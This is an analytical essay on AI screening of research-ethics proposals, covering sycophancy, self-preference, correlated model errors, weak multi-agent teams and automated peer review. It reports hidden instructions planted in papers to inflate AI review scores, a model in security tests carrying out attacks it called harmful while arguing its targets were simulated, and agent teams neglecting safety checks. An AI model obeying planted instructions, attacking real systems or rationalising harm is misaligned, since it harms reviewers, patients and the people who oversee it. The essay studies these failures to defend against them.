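An office could remove names before the model reads a proposal, but reviewers sometimes need to know who will do the work. For example, a surgeon's experience is relevant to the safety of a surgical trial. The office could have the model check the team's qualifications in one run and assess the study plan without them in another.

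Less is known about the effect of stated safeguards. No published test seems to have measured how adding an unsupported promise to a proposal changes the verdict. The nearest evidence comes from the test of SafeScientist's ethical reviewer, in which revising only the papers' text raised their ethics scores.

### When researchers argue back

Applicants can usually reply to a committee's concerns, and a model may give their reply too much weight. Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, had eight models answer multiple-choice questions and then showed them a different answer from another model. The models adopted the other answer 56% of the time when a user presented it as a reply with its full reasoning, but 44% of the time when they saw both answers side by side and had to choose.

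Users who said what the answer should be, without giving any reasoning, persuaded the model 84.5% of the time. Even models whose first answer had been correct gave in 76% of the time. Side-by-side comparison improved accuracy the most. When researchers dispute a flag, an office should therefore start a new session and show the model the flag and the reply together, without saying who wrote which. These results come from older models answering multiple-choice questions, which are much simpler than ethical objections, so the percentages probably won't carry over to committee work.

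Human reviewers change their minds less often than Kim and Khashabi's models. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) cites an analysis of ICLR 2024 and 2025 in which 17–23% of scores rose after the authors replied and about 1% fell. *From peer review nuances to best practices* (2026) found score changes in 29.7% of reviews, mostly by half a point. The comparison is loose, because Kim and Khashabi deliberately chose questions where about half of the first answers were wrong, and because paper authors often reply with new evidence. Like models, people respond to more than evidence. According to *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (2025), the other reviewers' average score was among the best predictors of whether a reviewer would change a rating.

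Writing style and prestige also sway human reviewers. Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment that found preliminary evidence that reviewers rate the same abstract lower when its English seems non-native. They also cite a study of the medical journal *Stroke*, where submissions from non-English-speaking countries did worse even after the researchers controlled for other factors. Conferences such as ICLR hide authors' names from reviewers partly because people favour famous institutions.

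A model's biases are easier to exploit than a committee's, though, because committee members have different tastes and applicants can't try out drafts on them. Anyone can run a public model on ten drafts in an afternoon and submit the one it rates highest. Tools that help researchers check an application before submission make this easier, although most people will use them to fix real problems. A committee could make gaming harder by screening with a different model, or at least a different prompt.

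### A proposal that claims minimal risk

Suppose a sleep laboratory wants to keep 40 healthy adults awake for 36 hours and test their memory. It writes in its proposal, "Risk is minimal. Staff will monitor participants throughout, and our group has run many such studies without incident." A model asked whether the study is minimal risk might simply repeat this confident, professional summary.

The office could instead have the model list every claim about safety, quote the passage that supports it, and write "none" if there isn't one. A good response would look like this:

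| Claim | Support in the proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Risk is minimal | None. Few people stay awake for 36 hours in daily life | Unsupported |
| Staff monitor participants throughout | The staffing plan lists nobody between midnight and 6 a.m. | Contradicted |
| Many earlier studies had no incidents | No number of studies, and no account of how staff recorded incidents | Cannot be checked |
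| All participants are healthy | The health questionnaire doesn't ask about epilepsy, which lack of sleep can make worse | Partly supported |

The model should then flag the proposal as not establishing minimal risk and send it to a person. It shouldn't label the study dangerous, because the laboratory may have good answers.

This method only examines what the authors chose to claim. The proposal never mentions how participants get home, and someone who drives after 36 hours awake could kill somebody. The prompt therefore needs a second question about what could go wrong at each stage, including after the study ends.

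If the laboratory replies that it has 20 years of experience and the risk is minimal, the model should keep all its flags. If the laboratory sends a new staffing plan that covers the night, the model should drop the flag about monitoring and keep the others. Pulipaka and colleagues score resisting pressure and updating on evidence separately, because a model that never changed its answer would resist pressure well but fail to update when it should.

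### Hidden instructions

Some authors hide instructions in their papers for an AI reviewer to give a favourable review. Human readers don't notice them, but a model may follow them. Zhu, Xiong and colleagues tested several such instructions on the papers GPT-5-mini had already reviewed for them. One general instruction raised the average score by only about 0.35 points and barely changed the comments. The most effective ones made the model give a perfect 10, which it had never done before, or list only one weakness, each in 30% of cases. For the older GPT-4o-mini, the rates were 57% and 81%, respectively.

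The newer model was more resistant, and the models of late 2026 may be even more so, but that needs testing. In safety screening, an instruction that removes one flag could be enough to get a dangerous proposal through. The committee would see an ordinary report, with no sign that a flag was missing.

Zhu, Xiong and colleagues wrote in 2025 that many conferences and publishers still had no explicit rule making hidden instructions misconduct or grounds for rejection. They called for hidden instructions to be treated like plagiarism and for submission systems to scan for them.

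Many venues have instead restricted how reviewers may use AI. Fichtl and colleagues checked the rules of 63 AI conferences in May 2026 and found that 13 banned reviewers from using AI, 32 allowed limited uses such as polishing language, and 17 had no policy. The last, AAAI, ran its own AI reviews. Of 48 medical journals, 28 banned reviewers from using AI. Bans reduce the number of papers that models read, but a reviewer who ignores one is still exposed to whatever the author has hidden in the paper. Ethics offices are better placed to deter applicants from hiding anything, because applicants have an employer and need the committee's approval for future work. The offices should announce a rule against it before they start using a model.

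### Defences and what they leave open

An office can **extract plain text** from every document, keep only what a human reader would see, and give the model that version. This removes much hidden material, but it can also lose figures, tables and scanned forms, and it doesn't stop visible persuasive writing from swaying the model. If the extracted text differs from the visible page, a person should look at the original.

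The software can also **separate instructions from content** by marking the proposal as material to assess and the committee's prompt as the only source of instructions. This lowers the risk, but models don't reliably ignore instructions inside the proposal. Zhu, Xiong and colleagues note that researchers developed most defences of this kind for other uses and had largely not tested how well they work on submitted documents.

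**Comparing verdicts on neutral rewrites** can show whether a proposal's tone affected its verdict. A second model rewrites the proposal in plain, even language, the screening model reads both versions in separate sessions, and a person examines any proposal whose verdict changes. The office should run each version several times, because chance alone will change some verdicts. The rewriting model could drop a detail that matters for safety. It may also follow a hidden instruction, so the office has to extract the plain text first. The comparison won't detect a promise of a nonexistent safeguard if both versions include it.

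**Human checks** can catch false promises, because a person can phone the laboratory and ask, for example, who works the night shift. But people are also swayed by confident prose and famous names, and they may defer to the model's report, so they should read the proposal before seeing the model's verdict. The checks should also include a random sample of proposals the model did not flag, because a successful manipulation would end up among them.

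## When a model reviews its own work or its developer's research

Suppose an AI company's research agent writes a plan for an experiment in which other agents book appointments on a clinic's website. The company could have the same model check the plan for hazards, which takes a minute and costs almost nothing. But if the model missed that fake bookings would take slots from patients when it wrote the plan, it may miss this again when checking it. A newer or smaller model from the same family might do better, though it was probably trained on much of the same text and may miss the same hazard.

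The developer also benefits if the project goes ahead, and it chooses the reviewer, writes the prompt and decides what to do with the answer. This conflict of interest would exist even if a person had written the plan and the model were an excellent reviewer.

### Higher scores for model-written papers

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) cites two 2024 studies, one by Liu and colleagues and one by Panickssery and colleagues, in which models acting as judges favoured their own answers. Some public leaderboards that use a model as the judge leave that model out of the ranking, assuming that this solves the problem.

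Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-REVal*, looked for the same preference in reviews of whole research papers. The results below come from a 2026 revision, which used newer models as reviewers. They took 100 human-written papers submitted to ICLR, ten on each of ten topics, and had a research agent write matching papers from their keywords. DeepSeek-R1 supplied the ideas and DeepSeek-V3 wrote the text. The agent predicted its results instead of running experiments. Li and colleagues capped each claimed improvement at the size reported in the matching human paper, so that the agent couldn't get better reviews by inventing larger improvements.

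Each paper then went through a simulated peer review with three reviewers, a reply from the authors, a second assessment and a summary by a senior reviewer. One model played all these roles. A paper counted as accepted if its average score was at least 6 out of 10.

| Reviewer | Average score (human / model papers) | Won the matched pair (human / model papers) | Accepted (human / model papers) |
|---|---|---|---|
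| GPT-5.5 | 5.44 / 5.77 | 19% / 47% | 47% / 56% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5.69 / 5.86 | 19% / 42% | 49% / 71% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.65 / 5.79 | 29% / 43% | 47% / 71% |

The differences in average score were small, but many papers were close to the cut-off, so acceptance rates rose by 9 to 24 percentage points.

No model in the table reviewed its own text, and only DeepSeek-V4-Pro is related to the models that wrote the papers. Its score gap of 0.17 points was smaller than GPT-5.5's gap of 0.33, which suggests that favoring related models doesn't explain the result. The reviewers seem to score model-written papers higher in general, so an office can't avoid this bias just by switching to another company's model.

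To check whether the model-written papers were simply better, Li and colleagues gave the 15 pairs with the largest gaps in favour of the model-written paper to people with graduate training in computer science, without saying who had written what. These readers preferred the human paper in 56.7% of judgments and the model-written one in 33.3%. This probably overstates how often people and models would disagree across all 100 pairs, because some of the largest gaps will have been due to chance. Still, it suggests that the models weren't detecting better work in the pairs where their preference was strongest.

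Writing style may partly explain this. When a model polished human papers paragraph by paragraph without changing their content, the average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94 once it had polished 40% of the text. Two applicants with identical studies could therefore get different verdicts because only one used a chatbot to tidy the wording.

A later stage of the simulation is more worrying for safety review. A model revised low-scoring papers in response to the reviews, and scores rose when the reviewer read them again. Li and colleagues then examined 230 complaints from the first reviews of 22 papers that the reviewer did not repeat in the second. The revision had fixed only 81 of them, so the reviewer dropped about two-thirds without a fix. Of these, 56 could not be fixed by rewriting because they required things like new comparisons, and the other 93 were fixable but still there.

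Some of this is chance, because a model lists somewhat different complaints each time it reads a paper. But a system that revises a plan until its own review finds no problems would treat all 230 as solved. The same could happen with a built-in reviewer like SafeScientist's, which revises the drafts it criticises. It is safer to keep each flag open until someone has checked the change meant to resolve it.

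The reviewers also scored papers about risks, bias or model failures 0.31 to 0.48 points lower than papers on new methods that had received the same scores from human reviewers. Human-written papers with more negative words in the abstract tended to get lower scores, but model-written papers with more negative words tended to get higher ones. Li and colleagues suspect that training models to give positive responses plays a part. If this carries over to proposals, those that are candid about risks would get lower scores for this reason too.

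### Models that make the same mistakes

A judge model can favour a similar model even when it has no preference for that model's style. If both models make the same factual error, the judge will mark the other model's wrong answer as correct.

Goel and colleagues tested this with nine judges, 39 other models and 8,707 difficult questions. Each model answered every question twice, once by choosing from a list of options and once in its own words. They used the multiple-choice answers to measure how similar two models were. Each judge then marked the free-text answers right or wrong without seeing the correct answers.

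Goel and colleagues' similarity measure works like kappa, except that the chance agreement it subtracts depends on the two models' accuracy. It counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and takes into account the probability each model gave to each option.

Judges gave higher marks to models more like themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this is legitimate, since good judges resemble good models. But after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlations were still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from its small relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, a model from another company. The Llama model had done better on the multiple-choice questions, scoring 51% to the small Qwen model's 41%.

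In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Among 71 models, this happened about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In another set of 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often. But one model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although they have no publicly known connection.

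Both studies also found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes, even when they come from different developers. Most of the evidence comes from multiple-choice questions answered by models from early 2025 or before, so the pattern may have changed. If it has continued, agreement among the strongest models of late 2026 is the least reassuring.

Kim and colleagues also noticed that a judge underrated models more accurate than itself, because it couldn't give credit for right answers to questions it got wrong. A laboratory that saves money by having an old model review a new model's plans might therefore get false alarms where the new model is right and the old one is wrong.

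### How much a second model adds

Suppose that two models each miss a share *m* of hazardous proposals. If a miss scores 1 and a catch scores 0, the product of the two models' scores is 1 only when both miss, so the average of that product over hazardous proposals is the probability that both miss.

By the definition of correlation, the average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the correlation *r* times the two standard deviations. A score that is 1 with probability *m* has an average of *m* and a standard deviation of √(*m*(1 − *m*)). This gives

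probability that both miss = *m*² + *r* × *m*(1 − *m*).

If each model misses 10% of hazardous proposals, the results are:

| Error correlation *r* | Both models miss | Share of the first model's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 3.7% | 63% |
| 0.6 | 6.4% | 36% |
| 0.9 | 9.1% | 9% |

A second model catches nine in ten of the first model's misses if their errors are independent, but only about one in three if the errors have a correlation of 0.6.

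The 0.6 is an illustration. It is unrelated to the 60% that Kim and colleagues found, which is how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. *r* describes whether the models fail on the same cases. A closer figure comes from Kim and colleagues' test on job applications, where models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions. The errors of two models of average accuracy from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65. Even this may be too high, because the test measured both models' errors against the same human ratings, so an odd human rating would look like a shared error. No published study seems to have measured *r* for hazards in research proposals.

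An office can estimate it with planted flaws. Suppose each model misses 20 of 100 altered proposals and both miss the same 14. Then

*r* = (0.14 − 0.20²) ÷ (0.20 × 0.80) ≈ 0.63.

If they had missed only 6 proposals in common, *r* would be about 0.13. The office can choose between two candidates for the second reader without the formula, by counting how many of the first model's misses each one catches.

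The better choice may be a weaker model. When the two miss rates differ, the probability that both miss is

*m*₁*m*₂ + *r* × √(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁) × *m*₂(1 − *m*₂)).

Suppose the first model misses 10%. Adding a related model that also misses 10%, with *r* at 0.6, lowers the joint miss rate to 6.4%. Adding an unrelated model that misses 20%, with *r* at 0.1, lowers it to 3.2%, even though that model misses twice as many on its own.

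### Committees of agents

Adding more copies of a model helps even less. Assume, for simplicity, that all the agents on a simulated committee succeed or fail together in a share *r* of cases and independently in the rest. For two agents, this gives the same result as the formula above. For five agents that each miss 10%, with *r* at 0.6, the chance that all five miss a hazard is

0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.1⁵ ≈ 6.0%.

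The three extra agents lowered the miss rate only from 6.4% to 6.0%. If the errors of all five agents had been independent, they would all have missed only one hazard in 100,000. This small gain is a reason for caution about simulated committees such as Mirror's, and it may help explain why Thorne and colleagues' council of five personas reviewed grant proposals no better than a single reading did. Giving each agent a different role might lower *r* by directing the agents to different passages, but an office would have to measure whether it does.

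Agents can also fail each other by leaving a problem for someone else to handle. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) compared single agents with teams whose members all ran on the same Claude model. In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient under $1,000. It couldn't do both, so the agents had to choose how much to prioritize safety over cost.

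With Claude Mythos Preview, programs built by teams caught a share of cases about 59 percentage points lower than programs built by single agents. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 but only about 1 point for Sonnet 4.6. On another task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models tested, at 3 points, so a good result on one task did not reliably predict a good result on another.

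Each team had a manager and eight programmers who each wrote one part. On the sepsis task, the teams were less likely than a single agent to test the finished program on real data, to notice that it was missing patients, and to fix it if they noticed. Once Srinivasan and colleagues accounted for these three behaviours, the single agents' average advantage fell from 24 points to 4.

Adding reviews did not reliably close the gap. Srinivasan and colleagues tried giving each programmer a reviewer, having the programmers review each other, and having the manager review everything, and then tried all three again with instructions to look for safety problems. Naming one programmer as safety lead, responsible for the whole program and free to change any part of it, worked better. The most reliable arrangement combined a safety lead with a written safety specification from the manager, though with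 Opus 4.6 the news recommender was still 8 points behind.

The task closest to research review was writing consulting proposals, some for clients who wanted help with things such as getting around sanctions. Teams of Opus 4.1 agents wrote proposals that were less ethical than a single agent's. Adding an ethics lead with authority over the team, outside its normal chain of command, raised the teams' ethics scores above the single agent's.

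Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave those scores using criteria from Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave, and two of the paper's four authors work at Anthropic, so this part of the study is a self-review. The sepsis scores are more reliable because they come from counting patients in held-out records. All the models were Anthropic's, and none of the teams was screening proposals.

The result nevertheless suggests a weakness in committees where each agent has its own topic. In the school app trial, a legal agent might check parental permission and a privacy agent might check where the answers are stored. The Monday download involves staffing, data and mental health, so each agent could leave it to another. One lead agent should have the entire proposal, a written list of outcomes that must not happen, and the power to hold the proposal until a person has looked at it. That would deal with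 problems that each agent leaves to another, but not with errors they all make, because the lead agent runs on the same model as the rest.

### Judging an action and taking it

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, an October report for the UK AI Security Institute, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 in simulated replays of a security test. They reported that the model often carried out attacks that it said, when asked directly, would harm real people.

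A model's correct verdict on a plan is weak evidence of how it will act while carrying out that plan. A developer might show that its model flags unauthorised contact with strangers in 99 of 100 test proposals, but the model might still contact strangers when that is the quickest way to finish a task. Testing how a model judges proposals can't replace testing how it behaves as an agent or running it in an isolated environment that limits what it can do.

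The finding also mildly supports using separate checks. Since the direct question often produced the right answer, a system that asked it in a new session before every risky action, and blocked the action if the answer was yes, might have stopped some of the attacks. Software the agent can't change would have to do the blocking. The question should leave out the agent's explanation, because Mythos 5 often argued on invalid grounds that its targets were part of the simulation, and a reviewer that read the argument might accept it.

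### When the developer stands to gain

The Common Rule bars ethics committee members from reviewing projects in which they have a conflicting interest. A company that screens its own AI research with its own model may have no such rule, since much of that research never goes to an ethics committee.

No published test seems to have measured whether models are more lenient towards the company that made them. A tester could adapt the experiment in which Macharla Vasu and colleagues changed only an author's university. The tester would attribute the same risky plan to the model's developer, a rival and an unknown start-up, then compare what the model flags in each case.

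Even if the model is impartial, the company can easily influence the outcome. Suppose the model flags a certain hazard in 80% of runs. If staff run it five times and keep the most favourable report, the chance that at least one report omits the flag is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. Staff could do this without being dishonest, because someone who believes the project is safe will tend to think the flag was a mistake and adjust the prompt.

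Outsiders have checked a developer's assessment of its own research in one case, though they reviewed a company's report rather than a model's verdict. In August 2026, Anthropic published a report on risks from its models, including how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, read a more detailed private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

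The public report was also less specific about the acceleration than the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version described AI as making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

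The public sentence matched the company's best estimate but left out the uncertainty around it. A summary of a model's screening report could do the same. "The model found no serious hazard" might accurately describe a report in which the model rated one hazard moderate and found too little detail in the plan to assess another.

A second case is closer to screening, although it involved records of finished work. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes Anthropic's search for incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. AI agents searched about 141,000 transcripts, and the company disclosed three incidents. The search had missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident. Anthropic found them in August while collecting transcripts for METR.

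The company then ran a far more thorough search, scanning about 481 million transcripts and having Claude read the 9.2 million that a first filter picked out. It found the four known incidents and no others as severe. But finding all four known cases is compatible with a miss rate as high as 53%, by the same calculation as for the 20 hazardous proposals earlier. The fourth incident came to light because an outside organisation was going to see the records.

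### Which remedies help

**Using another developer's model** is the most obvious remedy. It removes the worry that a model might favour its own company and probably lowers the error correlation somewhat. But in Kim and colleagues' data, sharing a company raised the rate of identical wrong answers by only 2 to 7 percentage points, so most of the similarity would remain after a switch. The preference for model-written text would probably remain too, since GPT-5.5 and Gemini showed it for papers written by DeepSeek. How often both models miss the same planted flaws is a better basis for choosing a second model than which company made it.

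Some companies will also be unwilling to send confidential plans to a competitor. They could instead run another developer's open model on their own machines. It may be less capable than their own model, but the calculation above shows that a weaker model can be more useful if it makes different errors.

Hiding who wrote a proposal should reduce favouritism towards a named company or university, but it does less to reduce self-preference. The reviewers in *LLM-REVal* preferred model-written papers even though they were told to judge on content alone. Rewriting proposals in a neutral style might remove the advantage of polished prose but would not correct shared errors. In AI research, the plan may also reveal the developer by mentioning an unreleased model or an unusual amount of computing power.

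**Outside reviewers** are the only remedy here that addresses the developer's control over the process, and how much they help depends on the terms of their review. These terms varied in METR's recent work for Anthropic. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. METR (2026) drafted a summary of its tests on Claude Mythos 5.2, and Anthropic could edit the draft before METR approved the final text.

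METR got much more access for its study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from other developers. Readers therefore can't check METR's conclusions. Still, METR was allowed to publish them and to list the important evidence it had to leave out.

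An outside reviewer can have its own interests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) appeared alongside the AI Security Institute's report on the same events. The institute was independent of the model's developer, but it had run the test itself, with internet access deliberately switched on. Two accounts from parties with different interests are still more useful than one, because a reader can look for points where they disagree.

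A developer that wants its screening to be credible could give an outside reviewer the original plan, the exact prompt, and the output of every run, including those it decided not to use. They should agree before the review starts on what the developer may redact, and the agreement should let the reviewer state publicly whether a redaction affected the review's conclusion.

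## Dividing the work between model and committee

A screening model's mistakes can do more harm if its clearance ends the review than if the committee still reads every proposal, because a committee member may notice a hazard that the model missed.

### A year of 2,000 proposals

Suppose an institution receives 2,000 proposals a year, 20 of them seriously hazardous, and screens them with a model that has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%. This is a heavy load for one institution, since the Health Research Authority's *Plan to enable safe, AI-powered innovation in health and social care research* counts 3,990 studies that received a final opinion from an ethics committee in the whole of the UK in 2025.

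| | Hazardous | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 198 | 216 |
| Cleared | 2 | 1,782 | 1,784 |
| Total | 20 | 1,980 | 2,000 |

Only one in 12 flagged proposals poses a serious hazard. Of the proposals the model clears, 99.9% are sound, but this is less reassuring than it may seem because 99% of all proposals were sound to begin with.

Suppose that people doing a full review catch 80% of serious hazards, and that they recognise every hazard that is correctly flagged.

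| Arrangement | Proposals people read in full | Hazards missed in an average year |
|---|---|---|
| Committee alone | 2,000 | 4 |
| Model adds flags to full review | 2,000 | 0.4 |
| Model's clearance ends review | 216 | 2 |

Adding the model's flags to a full committee review is the safest arrangement, because a hazard gets through only if both the model and the committee miss it. But the committee still has to read every proposal, and someone has to check 198 false alarms. If a full review takes three hours, skipping it for proposals the model clears saves about 5,350 hours a year. In this example, this arrangement also misses fewer hazards than the committee working alone.

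That is a serious argument for letting the model's clearances end review, but it assumes that people catch 80% of hazards. If they caught 95%, the committee alone would miss one a year, and relying on the model's clearances would double that. No published study seems to have measured the actual rate for serious hazards in real proposals, and it could be low. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment at a machine learning conference where only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw that the experimenters had inserted.

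The figure of 0.4 is probably too optimistic, since a hazard that the model misses may also be hard for people to spot. If members caught only 40% of those hazards, 1.2 a year would get through.

An institution could also send the proposals the model clears to one committee member instead of the full committee. If that member catches 60% of the hazards the model missed, 0.8 hazards a year still get through. The member's review also gives the institution some check on the model. If nobody reads the cleared proposals, the institution may learn that the model missed a hazard only after someone has been hurt.

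### Moving the cut-off

Suppose the model gives each proposal a risk score, and the office sets the cut-off score for flagging a proposal. The table shows invented results for four cut-offs, including the one used above (middle).

| Cut-off | Sensitivity | Specificity | Hazards flagged | False alarms | Proposals cleared | Hazards cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 75% | 95% | 15 | 99 | 1,886 | 5 |
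| Middle | 90% | 90% | 18 | 198 | 1,784 | 2 |
| Low | 95% | 70% | 19 | 594 | 1,387 | 1 |
| Very low | 100% | 40% | 20 | 1,188 | 792 | 0 |

Lowering the cut-off catches more hazards, but each step adds more false alarms per hazard. Moving from the high cut-off to the middle one catches three more hazards and adds 99 false alarms, or 33 per hazard. Moving to the low cut-off catches one more hazard and adds 396 false alarms, and catching the last hazard adds another 594. The office should keep lowering the cut-off as long as catching one more hazard is worth the extra unnecessary checks. If it considers a missed hazard as bad as 500 unnecessary checks, it should stop at the low cut-off.

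The right cut-off also depends on how the model and committee divide the work. When the model only adds flags, the committee still reads every proposal, so a miss by the model does less harm. Members who see flags on 1,208 of 2,000 proposals will also soon stop reading the flags. The middle or high cut-off therefore makes sense here.

If the committee doesn't review proposals the model clears, the office needs a much lower cut-off. Even the lowest cut-off in the table would save the committee from reviewing 792 proposals. But catching all 20 hazards in one year would not prove that the model will catch the next one, because showing a miss rate below 1% takes about 300 hazardous test cases.

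The office can also set different cut-offs for different problems, with a much lower one for unsafe drug doses than for missing training certificates.

### How much to delegate

Porsdam Mann and colleagues want a model adapted to each committee to help with reviews, with people making the difficult judgements and final decisions. The model would check each submission, suggest a review route, and then write a preliminary report with a tentative assessment of risks and benefits. It could also compare a proposed decision with the committee's earlier ones, point out inconsistencies, and look up precedents during meetings.

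They argue that this adaptation would make the model more accurate and more sensitive to local rules and culture. They also say it might partly make up for the model's lack of empathy, because the training data would include past decisions in which people had used empathy. This last claim seems the weakest, since minutes and decision letters record only part of what committee members noticed and weighed.

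The proposal also sets out the main objections. Members who think the model has done the hard part may engage less with the ethics of a study, and over time they could lose their skill at assessing it. The model may also learn the blind spots in past reviews. Weighing participants' rights against benefits to society is the committee's moral responsibility, and handing over even part of it could mean abdicating that responsibility. Brian Earp, a co-author of the proposal, asked in an interview with Kusterbeck who would be responsible if the AI missed something important.

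Joel Seah, another of the authors, told Kusterbeck that commercial review boards may be the first to adopt these tools because they can build them quickly. *Ethicists flirt with AI to review human research* (Zhao, 2025) reports critics' concern that such boards could put efficiency ahead of thoroughness.

In a later interview about the paper by Porsdam Mann and colleagues, Seah replied on the group's behalf to some of these objections. Seah argued that people struggle to correct their own biases even after someone points them out, while an institution can audit a model's outputs and retrain it. Seah also asked whether a committee with little ethics expertise might be right to defer somewhat to a model that had proved accurate, since a short training course doesn't make its members experts.

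Committee members without ethics expertise are the least able to tell when the model is wrong. Seah told Kusterbeck that doctors who use AI for diagnosis can check it against their medical training, but many ethics committees have no ethicist. Committees would therefore need strong evidence from testing before deferring to a model, and that evidence does not yet exist for the parts of ethics review that depend on judgement.

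The ERC's March 2026 rules are much stricter. They ban AI summaries and assessments of grant proposals, even when the AI runs on a local machine. They also forbid two uses that would leave the final decision to a person. Reviewers may not edit a first draft written by AI, and they may not ask an AI tool whether their own review is missing important points, because deciding what is important is part of the reviewer's judgement.

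The second ban would rule out the safest arrangement in the worked year, where a model adds flags after people have read every proposal. The ban is easier to defend for scientific merit, where the ERC wants a particular expert's opinion. In a safety review, a drug interaction is just as dangerous whoever notices it. A committee could therefore accept the ERC's reasoning about merit and still let a model look for hazards its members have missed.

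The UK's Animals in Science Committee, which advises the government on animal research, has not taken a side. *Generative AI in animals in science* (Robinson, 2026), a letter from the committee's chair to the responsible minister, lists possible uses that include an initial screen and a first analysis of harms and benefits, but endorses none of them. Robinson warns that one invented reference could have disastrous consequences if someone used it to justify a licence, and cites evidence that the most reliable leading models make something up in about 1 in 200 responses, and the least reliable in almost a third. If each screening report counts as one response, even the lower rate would mean that about ten of the 2,000 reports contained something made up.

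### The case against automated peer review

Baumann, Pei and colleagues (May 2026) argue in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* that AI systems should not yet write reviews of scientific papers. They set two minimum conditions for automation. It must preserve the variety of views that human reviewers bring, and it must not let authors raise their scores without improving the science.

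They tested the first condition on 75,800 reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2026. A detector had labelled about 21% of the reviews as AI-generated. They turned the reviews into embeddings and measured the similarity between reviews of different papers. The average similarity was slightly higher for the reviews labelled as AI-generated (0.486) than for the rest (0.467).

The gap was larger when they had AI agents review 60 of the papers. Similarity between reviews of the same paper was 0.882 for the agents and 0.811 for people. The agents also reused stock questions. The phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 21.7% of the papers, while the most common phrase in the human reviews appeared for fewer than 1%. Similar wording is to be expected if a second review adds little, though it doesn't prove that the two reviews found the same problems.

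For the second condition, Baumann and colleagues had a model rewrite each paper without new experiments, for about 25 cents per paper. The rewrites raised the AI reviewers' scores by an average of 0.45 points out of 10.

They also compared how well human and AI scores predicted the conference's decisions. When one accepted paper was paired with one rejected paper, the accepted paper had the higher human score about 82% of the time and the higher AI score about 71% of the time. This comparison somewhat favours people, because the chairs relied on the human reviews to make those decisions, and most papers probably had more human reviews than AI reviews to average.

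Baumann and colleagues answer four objections to their position:

- **Human reviewers are biased and inconsistent too.** They reply that different people make different mistakes, which partly cancel out, while models tend to share theirs.
- **Rewriting a paper makes it better.** It may read better, they say, but nobody has checked the changes, and many of the more substantive ones were interpretations that the results didn't support.
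- **AI will improve.** Future systems might meet both conditions, but this doesn't justify using ones that fail today, and someone would still have to decide who is accountable.
- **Nobody can enforce a ban.** They don't propose a ban on all assistance. They object to automating judgements that affect decisions before anyone has evaluated the system.

The first reply is stronger for safety screening than for paper scores, because a committee doesn't average its members' opinions about a hazard and may need only one person who doesn't share the others' blind spots to notice it. Baumann and colleagues also argue that nobody can show AI to be less biased, because paper quality has no ground truth. That is less of a problem in safety screening, where a tester can plant a hazard in a proposal and check whether the model or the committee finds it.

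More favourable evidence had come out a month earlier. In its 2026 round, the AI conference AAAI gave authors and reviewers clearly labelled AI reviews alongside the human ones. A multi-step system with web search produced all the AI reviews in less than a day. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that this system was much better than an unaided model at finding errors planted in published papers. In a survey with 5,834 responses, people preferred the AI reviews on several criteria, including technical accuracy. Baumann and colleagues put the number at six of nine, but add that respondents also thought the AI reviews more likely to dwell on minor issues and to contain technical errors.

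These findings are mostly compatible, because AAAI used AI reviews to supplement human reviews, and Baumann and colleagues mainly oppose using them as a replacement. A survey also measures whether people like a review, which may have little to do with whether it caught the most serious problem.

Baumann and colleagues want conferences to test a system's resistance to manipulation, show that its false-alarm rate is acceptable, and publish the model version and prompts before deploying it. They cite false-alarm rates as high as 35% for tools that look for errors in papers. An ethics office should meet the first two requirements, but publishing its exact prompt would help applicants tune their drafts to it. The office could instead show the prompt to an outside auditor and tell applicants which model it uses and what it uses the model for.

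### The randomised experiment at ICML 2026

The best experimental evidence on people working with language models in peer review comes from ICML, a machine learning conference that received 24,661 papers in 2026. One of its two policies for reviewers banned language models entirely. The other let reviewers use them to understand papers and polish their own writing, but not to judge a paper or draft a review.

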